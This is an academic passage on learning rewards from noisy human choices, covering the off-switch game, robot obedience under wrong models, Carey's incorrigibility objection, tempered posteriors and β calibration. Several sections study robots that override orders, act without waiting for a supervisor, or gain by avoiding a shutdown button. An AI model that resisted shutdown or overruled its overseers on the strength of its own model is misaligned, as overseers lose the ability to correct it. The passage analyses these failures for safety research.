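Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same reasoning to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot is considering an action whose reward to the person, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational person allows it exactly when U is positive, so the robot's incentive to wait is

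Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the EVPI for the choice between acting and switching off. It is positive whenever U could have either sign under the posterior, and it approaches zero as the posterior narrows. If the proposed action is to replace answer A with answer B, U is B's lead, and the EVPI column above gives the incentive.

With a perfectly rational person, even a tiny incentive is enough, because waiting never has a negative expected value. People make mistakes, however, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who allows the action with probability σ(βU). For a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, they derived

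Δ = s² × E[slope] − |m| × P(override)

The slope is how fast the probability of permission rises with U, and an override is any decision that reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the person's decision. The second is the loss that overrides would cause if they were independent of U.

More data shrinks s² in proportion to 1/n, but the predicted probability of an override approaches a positive constant. So unless m is zero, Δ eventually becomes negative and the robot acts without waiting. For example, suppose the robot assumes that its supervisor has β = 10 and so would wrongly reject an action worth 0.374 only about 2% of the time. With the posterior from the three-option example, the robot expects to gain about 0.005 by waiting if it has seen 100 comparisons, but to lose about 0.010 if it has seen 300. In the second case it acts without waiting,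 even though the supervisor would probably have been right to stop it.

A robot can also be right not to wait for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. In their simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the reward it earned, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The reward was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. They left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

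### Obedience under a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies some of those effects in a setting where a robot learns from orders. In each round, a person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or takes the action that is best under its own estimate of the reward. With a correct model, a robot that acts on the posterior mean gets at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys. It can get more only by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to obey only optimal orders.

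Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong noise level, β. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate takes the same actions as before, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate. A robot that uses the posterior mean may act differently, because β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior. They see this as a reason to prefer the simpler maximum-likelihood estimate over the theoretically optimal posterior mean. But the result covers only the choice among actions. Whether a robot should ask a question that carries a known penalty depends on the scale of the reward and on the remaining uncertainty, which a point estimate doesn't measure.

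Missing features did more harm. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot missing some of those features disobeyed too often and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, and it still earned more than the always-obedient one. One reason for the disobedience is that a robot refuses any order that no reward in its hypothesis space makes optimal. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the only two features the robot knows. No weighting of those features makes the middle action best, so the robot will refuse an order to take it even if the person has a good reason for giving that order.

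Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each ordered action is best under a reward estimate based on that order alone. If too many orders fail this check, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved performance when features were missing and did not reduce it otherwise. It would not detect the error in the three-option example, because each option is best under some reward, so any single order passes.

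### Carey's objection and the replies

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that the case for deference fails exactly when people most need it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which.

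In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about θ. If θ is 1, the result is a loss of 50. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average for the whole game is negative. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, since the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing.

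Forcing the robot to obey the button makes the game worth playing again only if the robot cannot avoid situations in which the button works. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown can also fail, because a large reward leads even a correctly programmed robot to shut down, and one that exactly replaces the reward lost by shutting down doesn't work if avoiding the button brings a small benefit.

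Carey points out that Milli and colleagues' theorem requires a correct posterior. He also objects to their proposal to test the model during a period of obedience. If the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, the robot will predict every order perfectly, pass the test and then perform the bad action. Carey wants shutdown to depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, so that shutdown still works if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong.

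*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being about whether this kind of disobedience is a feature or a bug. The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different risks. Milli and colleagues show what a robot with a good model gains by overruling a fallible person. In Carey's game, fewer than 1% of the person's orders are mistaken, so the robot can gain almost nothing by disobeying. The size of the loss also depends on his numbers, and the original game would have a positive expected value if the sign error occurred in fewer than about 6% of cases.

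Carey's central point does not depend on those numbers. Without a correct posterior, a robot's willingness to defer is only as reliable as its model, and a wrong noise model can produce the same certainty as the programming error he describes. Adding uncertainty does not fully solve the problem, since *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much of it makes a system perform poorly. According to *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm at that time gave a system an incentive to accept corrections across a plausible range of simple test cases.

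### When the posterior determines the data

The closest reward θ† depends on the mix of questions, so it stays fixed only while the mix does. If the system uses its posterior to pick the questions, the posterior changes the mix, which changes θ†, and the posterior then moves towards the new θ†.

Systems that learn rewards efficiently often choose the question with the greatest expected information gain, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) do for comparisons in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. This gain is the uncertainty about the answer under the whole posterior, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the reward. The system computes both quantities from its own posterior and an assumed Bradley–Terry model. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, note that errors in a posterior learned from imperfect demonstrations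 carry over into this choice, so a robot uses its early questions to correct them. In their simulations, discarding what the demonstrations implied about poorly taught features improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such a process can settle. They define an equilibrium as a pairing of behaviour and belief in which the behaviour is optimal given the belief, and the belief gives probability only to parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the data that the behaviour generates. They proved that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. For a system that selects questions, the selection rule takes the place of optimal behaviour.

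The three-option example has an equilibrium under the information-gain rule. With many comparisons, the information gain for a pair is proportional to q(1 − q) times the posterior variance of the difference, where q is the predicted probability. The system keeps asking about the pair with the largest gain, which evens out the gains across pairs. Solving for equal gains together with the score equations gives a mix of 39% A–B questions, 34% A–C and 27% B–C. At this mix, the closest reward puts B ahead of A by 0.27, and its predictions lead the system to keep the same mix. The lead is smaller than the 0.37 from equal numbers of questions, but the order is still wrong. After 1,000 questions, the posterior gives A about a 0.15% chance of being better than B.

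Under other rules for choosing questions, the ranking never settles. Suppose a developer distrusts short answers, so the system asks A–B, A–C and B–C questions in the ratio 10:1:1 whenever B leads, and in equal numbers whenever A leads. Because it asks A–C and B–C equally often, the fitted leader is whichever of A and B has won more comparisons. While B leads, A wins an average of 6.1 of every 12 questions and B wins 5.45, so A catches up. While A leads, A wins an average of 1.15 of every three questions and B wins 1.40, so B catches up. The lead therefore keeps switching, with B ahead for about 61% of the questions, while the posterior narrows around a reward that rates A and B equally. If the developer reversed the rule, whichever option led would extend its lead, and chance in the early answers would decide which one the system became certain of.

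Yaw Nyarko described cycles of this kind in 1991, in *Learning in Mis-Specified Models and the Possibility of Cycles*. His learner is a monopolist who estimates demand from sales but never considers the real demand curve. In a version that Esponda and Pouzo use, true average sales are 42 − 4 × price, and the seller can charge 2 or 10. The seller considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. At a price of 2, average sales are 34, which fits only the curve 40 − 3 × price. That curve predicts revenue of 68 at a price of 2 and 100 at a price of 10, so the seller switches to 10. Real revenue there is only 20, and every curve that fits the new sales predicts revenue above 53 at a price of 2. The seller therefore keeps switching between the two prices.

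### Adaptive questions under a correct model

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, proved a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for questions that depend on earlier answers. They study comparative judgement, in which assessors rank students' work by repeatedly picking the better of two pieces. If the following three conditions hold, along with some routine ones, the posterior concentrates on the true scores and has the same normal limit as in the ordinary theorem:

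- Given the past and the chosen pair, each answer follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true scores.
- The system keeps asking about every pair, so that no pair's share of the questions falls to zero.
- The average information per question settles to a limit that covers every difference in score.

The first condition matters most. The surprise is the difference between an answer, coded as 1 or 0, and the predicted probability of a 1. At the true scores, it has a mean of zero on every question, however the system chose the question. The total gradient is then a martingale, a running sum in which each new term has an expected value of zero given the past. The martingale versions of the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem replace the ones for independent data, and the rule for selecting questions affects only how fast the system learns.

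When the human model is wrong, the mean surprises cancel only when added together across questions. In the three-option example, if each pair is asked about equally often, the closest reward's predictions are off by 14 percentage points on every pair, and these errors cancel only at that mix of questions. If the selection rule changes the mix, the errors no longer cancel, and the posterior moves towards a different reward. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about adaptive questions under a wrong human model.

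Jayasinghe and colleagues also found that some selection rules can violate the second condition. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, a rule that always asked the question with the most uncertain answer covered only 49% of the pairs. Choosing 20% of the questions at random raised this to 72%. The random questions restore the theorem's guarantee under a correct model, although the rankings were about as accurate without them. With unequal noise, random questions can make the error larger. In the three-option example, they move the mix of questions back towards equal numbers, which increases B's false lead.

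Their robustness test covers a milder kind of error. With ten items, 100 comparisons and moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses barely changed the ranking's accuracy. Coin tosses pull the choice probabilities for every pair towards 50% in the same proportion, so they don't favour any item, whereas noise concentrated on a single option can.

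## Estimating the noise level together with the reward

The most direct remedy for a wrong noise level is to estimate β instead of fixing it in advance. A system can calibrate β on choices where the reward is already known, or infer β and the reward together. Both methods work best when the noise has the assumed form and only its level is unknown.

### Calibration on a known reward

The woman at the vending machine gets tea on 70% of her visits, but those choices determine only the product of β and the reward difference, which is 0.85. Suppose she likes still and sparkling water equally, and someone offers her a bonus worth one unit for getting sparkling. If she then gets sparkling 62% of the time, her β is 0.5, because σ(0.5) is about 62%. The system can then calculate that she prefers tea by 0.85/0.5, or 1.7 units.

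This takes a lot of data. After 20 such choices, the estimate of β has a standard deviation of 0.46, almost as large as β itself, and reducing that to 0.07 takes about 1,000 choices. A system that treats a rough estimate as exact will again be overconfident about the reward. The noise must also be the same in both tasks. Calibrating on a new machine with legible labels would give a β that is too high for the old one.

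Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration in 10 by 10 gridworlds where each square had one of four colours. A reward function gave each colour a value, and the four values formed a vector of length 1. They represented the possible vectors by a grid of 1,000 points so that they could compute the posterior exactly. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot at a chosen point on its path. For each type of feedback, the researchers took five responses for each of four known rewards and chose the β that made those responses most probable. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more responses.

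The experiment compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the person's real β (the oracle). The measure was regret, the reward lost by acting on the posterior mean, scaled so that a random policy scores 1 and the best policy scores 0. When people were very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the oracle. The fitted values were off by only about 0.05 on average, but these simulated people followed the Boltzmann model exactly.

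### Overestimating and underestimating β

The default did the most harm when it was too high. When it was too low, regret barely changed, although the squared error in the reward values increased. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring towards a low β when no accurate estimate is available.

The two-reward example has the same asymmetry. Overestimating β there made the system almost certain of the false reward within 10 comparisons. If the system underestimates β, assuming 0.1 when the person's real β is 5, the true reward gains 0.049 nats per comparison. The system still reaches the right answer, but it needs about 94 comparisons to reach odds of 100 to 1, instead of 7 with the correct β.

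A low β is not always safe, however, because it inflates the inferred rewards. This matters when the system compares them with rewards it learned in another way, as the household robot did when it put tidiness ahead of dinner.

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions about a single choice. First, if the person chooses optimally, the true reward has the highest likelihood for every assumed β. Second, the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, meaning that its posterior has lower entropy (is less spread out). Third, if the person chooses a worse option, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

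The proof of the second proposition covers only the extremes of β. At β = 0, every reward predicts the choice equally well, so a uniform prior stays uniform. As β goes to infinity, only rewards under which the chosen option is best keep any probability. Between these extremes, confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose a person picks X over Y, and the system considers only two rewards with equal prior probability, one that makes X better by 0.1 and one by 10.

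| Assumed β | Likelihood if X is better by 0.1 | Likelihood if X is better by 10 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% and 50% |
| 1 | 52% | almost 100% | 34% and 66% |
| 10 | 73% | almost 100% | 42% and 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% and 50% |

Raising β from 1 to 100 makes this posterior less confident. The example also contradicts the first proposition. If X is really better by 0.1, the person chose optimally, yet the other reward has the higher likelihood at every positive, finite β. The proof fails here because it leaves out the normalizing sum in the Boltzmann formula.

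The third proposition is correct for comparisons between two options, but with more options its proof gives only an upper limit on the likelihood. If three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 and the person picks the second, the likelihood of the true reward rises from 33% at β = 0 to 40% at β = 1, and falls towards zero only at higher β. The simulations therefore support the advice to prefer a low β more than the propositions do.

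### Biases that a fitted β can absorb

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who systematically misjudged the value of their actions and then chose with Boltzmann noise at β = 1. The default β was therefore exactly right for the noise but did not account for the bias. When the simulated people gave demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret both for myopic people, who discounted the future too heavily, and for people who gave too much weight to the most intense moments of an experience. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, though the standard errors were about 0.1.

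Fitting β did not help when people were optimistic, meaning that they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. To find out why, the researchers calculated the best β separately for each reward. It was nearly the same across rewards for myopic people, so a value calibrated on one reward worked for another, but it varied more for optimistic people.

They also measured the KL divergence from a biased person's behaviour to the Boltzmann model's predictions under many different rewards. Every reward fitted about equally badly under extreme optimism and about equally well under extreme myopia. In the myopic case, the fitted β still did worse than the perfect model, so a good fit didn't guarantee the right reward.

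### Choosing which kind of feedback to ask for

A system that chooses its own questions uses β twice, to pick a question and to interpret the answer. In another simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations very noisy (β = 0.1). Using the right β to choose the type of feedback mattered a great deal, because the default of 1 made comparisons look less useful than they were. When the researchers instead set the default high enough to overestimate β for every type of feedback, using the right β to interpret the answers became more important.

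They then recruited seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. To make demonstrations hard, they ran the grid at six steps per second and had the agent keep sliding unless the person pressed a key. For each reward, the system fitted β to feedback on the other four. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most clearly when the system chose between feedback types (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

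The study's 35 trials are not fully independent, because trials from the same person share that person's habits and most of the calibration data. Participants also pursued rewards assigned by the researchers. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration depends on people being able to adopt an assigned reward, which may be difficult outside an experiment.

### A joint posterior over reward and β

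In joint inference, the system puts a prior on both β and the reward, and updates the probability of every combination of the two after each choice. This requires no calibration task.

For the woman at the vending machine, the posterior eventually stops narrowing. Suppose the prior limits β to between 0.25 and 4, and gives equal probability to every doubling of β or of the reward difference. Even after unlimited visits, the posterior for how much she prefers tea still runs from 0.21 to 3.4. It gives a 44% probability to a difference above 1, the point at which a robot should fetch tea from another floor. Assuming β = 2 gave zero probability to the trip being worthwhile, whereas this posterior gives the system a reason to ask her.

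In the two-reward example, the list of rewards fixes the scale, so the data can determine β. "X better by 1" matches the real 52.5% exactly at β = 0.1. "Y better by 0.02" can get no closer than 50%, at β = 0, which leaves a divergence of 0.00125. The posterior therefore eventually concentrates on the true reward. With each reward at its best β, it takes about 3,700 comparisons to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the true one.

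A full posterior takes longer to favor the true reward because it averages over β. The true reward fits only if β is close to 0.1, while the false one predicts nearly the same choices for a wide range of values. With a uniform prior on β from 0 to 5 and X chosen in exactly the expected share of comparisons, the false reward leads by about 11 to 1 after 150 comparisons, which is far less false confidence than when β is treated as known. The odds are even after about 1,700 comparisons and reach 100 to 1 for the true reward after about 5,000.

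### A low β as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the joint posterior to detect when a robot doesn't understand what a person wants. The paper calls the inferred β the robot's situational confidence. If some reward in the hypothesis space explains the person's behaviour, that reward should have a high β. If none does, the behaviour looks random under all of them, so every β should be low. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. To make β values comparable between rewards, the paper restricts rewards to vectors of length 1.

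In their first experiments, 12 people guided a robot arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot computed a posterior over nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and 19 weightings of three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop.

When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weighting a high β. When they asked people to keep it away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model, the posterior was spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

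Two other tasks showed the limits of the method. With a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. When a demonstration followed such a path, the robot inferred with high β that the person cared about the laptop. In the other task, the robot knew the relevant feature, closeness to the table, but people lowered the cup gradually, while the formula favoured pushing it down at once. A single demonstration looked noisy as a result, and the robot clearly identified the correct weighting only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

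Combining demonstrations did not always make the warning more reliable. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) says in summary that pooled demonstrations led to a confident, correct answer when the robot knew the feature, and that β stayed low for every weighting when it did not. In the detailed results for the laptop task, however, pooling concentrated the posterior on the correct weighting but lowered the most likely β to about 1, from about 100 for a good single demonstration, because two people had come too close to the laptop. In the task with the overlapping features, pooling still left the wrong laptop weighting somewhat ahead of the others, although with a low β.

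A low β makes each demonstration weaker evidence about the reward, but small differences in divergence still add up. With enough demonstrations, the posterior can become nearly certain of a wrong reward while β remains low, so the robot has to act on the low β itself rather than rely on a wide posterior.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) reports this combination in a simulated robot arm that helps a person steer it towards a goal. When the person headed for a goal missing from the robot's list, the probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1. But the fitted β stayed low for all of them. A robot that took control in proportion to that probability would have steered to the wrong place. The paper's method gives the person a share of control equal to 1/β, or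 full control if β is below 1, so it left the person in charge. The robot could then ask for demonstrations and add the new goal to its list.

Bobu and colleagues also tested the idea on physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Updating the full joint posterior was too slow for this, so they estimated β from how efficiently the push changed the features the robot knew. In a study with 12 new participants, robots that estimated β had lower regret than robots with a fixed β when the person was correcting a feature the robot didn't know, such as the angle of the cup. The difference was not significant when the robot knew the feature.

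The researchers note that a flexible hypothesis space may contain some wrong reward that explains almost any input, and that only more varied data can rule it out. Their experiments covered only simple movements with few features. A low β doesn't show whether the reward is missing or the human model is wrong. It also doesn't necessarily mean that anything is missing, since β = 0.1 in the two-reward example correctly describes a very noisy person.

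### One β or several in the three-option example

Unequal noise made B look better than A in the three-option example, and estimating a single β doesn't change this. The scale of the closest reward was already free, so a free β adds no flexibility. We also can't detect the error from the fitted β. With rewards centred at zero and scaled to length 1, it is about 1.05, the same value we would get from a person with equal noise whose true choice shares matched the model's predictions.

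Alternatively, the model can use more than one β. If comparisons that involve A share one β and the B–C comparison has its own, the model matches the real noise and recovers the true reward up to scale. But we can't tell from the data that A is the option to single out. The table gives the closest rewards for each way of sharing β, scaled so that the best option is worth 2 and C is worth 0.

| Comparisons that share a β | A | B | Average divergence |
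|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.48 | 2 | 0.059 |
| A–B and A–C | 2 | 1.01 | 0 |
| A–B and B–C | 2 | 1.87 | 0 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.28 | 2 | 0.002 |
| None | 2 | anything between 0 and 2 | 0 |

When A–C and B–C share a β, the model puts B far ahead and sets the β for A–B to zero, which makes either answer to that comparison equally likely. This fits so well that it would take about 2,800 comparisons to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a perfectly fitting model.

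If every pair has its own β, that β can compensate for any size of reward difference. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. The data then identify only the order of the options, and only if we assume that every β is positive, so that people choose the better option more often than not.

The order of A and B also has to be learned entirely from direct comparisons between them. If A is chosen in 55% of these, it takes about 540 of them to bring the probability that B is better down to 1%, assuming a flat prior on that pair's log odds. A prior that favors similar β values across pairs would make the other comparisons informative too, but it would also bring back some of the reasoning that wrongly put B first.

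### A different β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose setting β separately for every comparison used to train a language model. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The method then sets

β = σ(k × (t − D))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls beyond it. In the main experiment, k was 30 and t was 0.4, so a D of 0.3 gave a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gave a β of 0.05.

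The researchers used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated the human labels, usually marking the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

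| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

At three to one, fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 or assigning it at random did about as badly as β = 1. This is expected because most labels favour the biased answer, and changing β equally for all labels doesn't change which answer wins.

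The judge changes the outcome because β depends on which answer the person chose. With three biased labels for every correct one, the training loss favours the correct answer if its label has a β more than three times that of a biased label. The judge's values can easily differ by a factor of 20. Horter and colleagues also tried a β based only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias. On a smaller set of 205 questions, this gave an accuracy of 9.4%, about the same as with β = 1, whereas a β based on the chosen answer gave 54.6%.

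Because β depends on which answer the human chose, the method no longer uses a human model. If the correct answer's reward is higher by 2, the formula gives a probability of 87% to choosing it (at β = 0.95) and 48% to choosing the biased answer (at β = 0.05), which add up to more than 100%. The method instead minimizes an adjusted loss, using outside information about which choices to trust. Lowering β also differs from lowering the learning rate η of a tempered posterior, because it changes which reward difference fits a comparison best, not just how much the comparison counts.

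The results depend heavily on how well the judge detects each bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues note that performance did not get worse in those four cases, but with β = 1 it was already close to zero overall, so it had little room to fall.

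They also used labelled correct answers to tune k and t, and 20 labelled examples per bias to fix cases where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way. Real annotators' mistakes may be harder to recognize than biases that questions were written to trigger. The researchers also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the judge can overrule people's stated preferences. In the three-option example, a judge that correctly estimated how hard A is to assess could set the right β for each pair and recover the true reward. A judge biased against long answers could lower β whenever someone chose A, which would strengthen the error.

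## Tempered posteriors and the choice of the learning rate

An analyst who distrusts the human model can keep it and give the data less weight. A tempered posterior does this by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting the learning rate η to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Values in between reduce the weight of every observation by the same factor. Statisticians also call the tempered posterior a power, fractional or α-posterior.

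### Fewer effective observations

Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies every log-likelihood ratio by η. After n choices, then,

log posterior odds of r against s ≈ log prior odds + ηn × [K(s) − K(r)]

In the tempered posterior, n choices carry the weight of ηn. The sign of the bracket doesn't depend on η, so for any fixed η above zero the odds still come to favour the reward with the smaller KL divergence, but more slowly.

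The limiting shape follows the same pattern. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, prove a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for tempered posteriors under a wrong model. In large samples,

tempered posterior ≈ normal with centre θ̂ and covariance V⁻¹/(ηn)

As before, θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and V is the curvature of the expected log-loss. Tempering widens the posterior but does not move its centre.

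In the three-option example, the closest reward puts B ahead of A by 0.374, although A is better. A typical 95% interval for B's lead is 0.374 ± 1.96 × 3.03/√(ηn), which excludes the true order once ηn passes about 250. The table shows when this happens for several values of η. The last column shows when the system typically stops asking an always-correct doctor to compare the two answers, given a penalty of 0.005 for asking.

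| η | Comparisons until the interval excludes the true order | Comparisons until the system stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| 0.01 | 25,000 | 17,000 |

The delay has some value because it gives the system more time to ask and learn that A is better. But the delay comes only from learning everything more slowly. With η = 0.1 and a correct human model, the system would need ten times as many comparisons to reach the same confidence in a true conclusion. The delay also doesn't improve the estimate itself. After 2,500 comparisons, B's estimated lead has a real standard deviation of only 0.06, so B still ranks first in almost every dataset.

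Avella Medina and colleagues nevertheless find a sense in which some tempering always helps. They consider a researcher who thinks the model is wrong with a small probability ε, and they measure the expected KL divergence from the correct posterior to the tempered one. In one dimension, if the closest value is off by δ and both posteriors have the same curvature V, this is approximately

½ [η(1 + εnVδ²) − 1 − ln η]

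The divergence is smallest at η = 1/(1 + εnVδ²), which is always below 1. With this η, the divergence grows logarithmically in δ², while with η = 1 it grows in proportion to δ².

This result depends on ε shrinking in proportion to 1/n, which keeps the best η away from zero. If the researcher is certain that the model is wrong, ε is 1 and the best η shrinks as the data grow. For example, if the closest reward is off by 0.1 and the ordinary posterior has a standard deviation of 3/√n, the best η is 0.2 after 3,600 comparisons and 0.06 after 14,400, so no fixed value is best for both.

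### The difference between lowering η and lowering β

Lowering η and lowering β both make choices weaker evidence, so they are easy to confuse. The difference lies in the normalizing term of the Boltzmann model. For a person who picks X over Y when X is better by r, the log-likelihood is

ln σ(βr) = βr − ln(1 + exp(βr))

Tempering multiplies both terms by η, whereas lowering the noise level from β to ηβ recalculates the second term:

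| Change | Log-likelihood of choosing X |
|---|---|
| Temper with η | ηβr − η ln(1 + exp(βr)) |
| Lower β to ηβ | ηβr − ln(1 + exp(ηβr)) |

If the person picks X with probability p, the tempered likelihood is highest where σ(βr) = p, whatever η is, so tempering doesn't change the best-fitting reward. Lowering β to ηβ does change it, because the likelihood is then highest where σ(ηβr) = p.

In the two-reward example, the person's real β is 0.1 but the system assumes 5. The real value is 0.02 times the assumed one, so tempering with η = 0.02 might look like the right correction.

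| System | Reward that gains | Nats gained per comparison | Comparisons to reach odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5, η = 1 | False | 1.68 | 3 |
| β = 5, η = 0.02 | False | 0.034 | 137 |
| β = 0.1, η = 1 | True | 0.0013 | 3,500 |

At β = 5, each choice of Y counts 5.9 times as much against the true reward as each choice of X counts for it. Tempering shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the false reward still gains whenever the person picks Y more than 14.5% of the time, and she picks it 47.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the two weights are almost equal, and the false reward would gain only if she picked Y more than 48.8% of the time.

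Tempering does prolong the prior's influence. Prior odds of a million to one in favour of the true reward lasted for nine comparisons in the ordinary posterior, but last for about 410 with η = 0.02.

For measurements with normal errors and a variance σ² fixed in advance, dividing the log-likelihood by 25 has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying σ² by 25, because the normalizing term doesn't involve the mean being estimated. In Huggins and Miller's example, the observations have a standard deviation of 5 but the model assumes 1, so setting η = 1/25 raises the coverage of 95% intervals from about 30% to 95%. Much of tempering's reputation comes from models of this kind, but the result doesn't carry over to the Boltzmann model, where the normalizing sum depends on the reward. Even in normal models, the equivalence fails when the analyst also infers σ², because η and 1/σ² are interchangeable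 in the exponent of the likelihood but not in the factor in front of it, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) note in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

### Duplicated and correlated answers

Tempering exactly corrects the error of counting each observation several times. Suppose the vending machine's software mistakenly records every visit four times. The woman gets tea on 70 of 100 visits, but the system receives 280 teas in 400 records. It treats the records as independent, so its likelihood is the correct one raised to the fourth power. With the correct β of 0.5, its 95% interval for her preference runs from 1.27 to 2.12, when it should run from 0.84 to 2.55. Intervals computed this way contain the true value in only 67% of datasets.

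Setting η = 1/4 takes the fourth root of the likelihood and restores the correct posterior. If the data contain every answer k times, η = 1/k corrects the posterior exactly for any prior and any number of answers. This works because the human model was correct for each visit, and the only error was in the number of visits. If the software had duplicated only some visits, a single η would not be enough, and each record would need its own weight.

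Correlated answers cause a milder version of the same problem. For the man whose taste in music depended on what he had heard earlier that day, D was 9.6 times V, so his 1,000 answers carried about as much information as 104 independent ones. Setting η = 1/9.6 gives the posterior the right width and restores 95% coverage in large samples. For pairs taken from random rankings of K equally good responses, the right η is 3/(K + 1), or 0.6 with four responses.

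These corrections work for every reward difference at once because D is the same multiple of V in every direction. When the ratio varies with direction, a single number can't turn V⁻¹/n into the sandwich covariance. In the three-option example, η would have to be 0.96 to give the right width for B's lead over A, 0.88 for A's lead over C and 1.30 for B's lead over C.

### Unequal noise in linear regression

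In the discussion so far, tempering changes only how wide the posterior is and how fast it narrows. Grünwald and van Ommen found a case in which it also improves where the posterior concentrates.

Their simplest experiment fits polynomials to pairs (X, Y). The model puts a prior on the polynomial's degree, up to 50, and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every X. In the real data, a coin toss determines how each point is generated. On heads, X is uniform between −1 and 1, and Y is normal noise around zero. On tails, both X and Y are exactly zero. Roughly half the points lie at (0, 0), on the line Y = 0 that the analyst hopes to find.

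This flat line, with half the variance of the noisy points, is the distribution in the model with the smallest KL divergence from the real one. It gives the right mean at every X, the best predictions by squared error and a correct estimate of the average squared error. The prior also gives the simplest models substantial probability, so one would expect the posterior to settle on this line.

With 100 points, the ordinary posterior's average curve followed the noise, though less than a least-squares fit did. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complex models. Ordinary Bayes worked very well on the data without the points at (0, 0), so those points, which lay exactly on the correct line, were causing the error.

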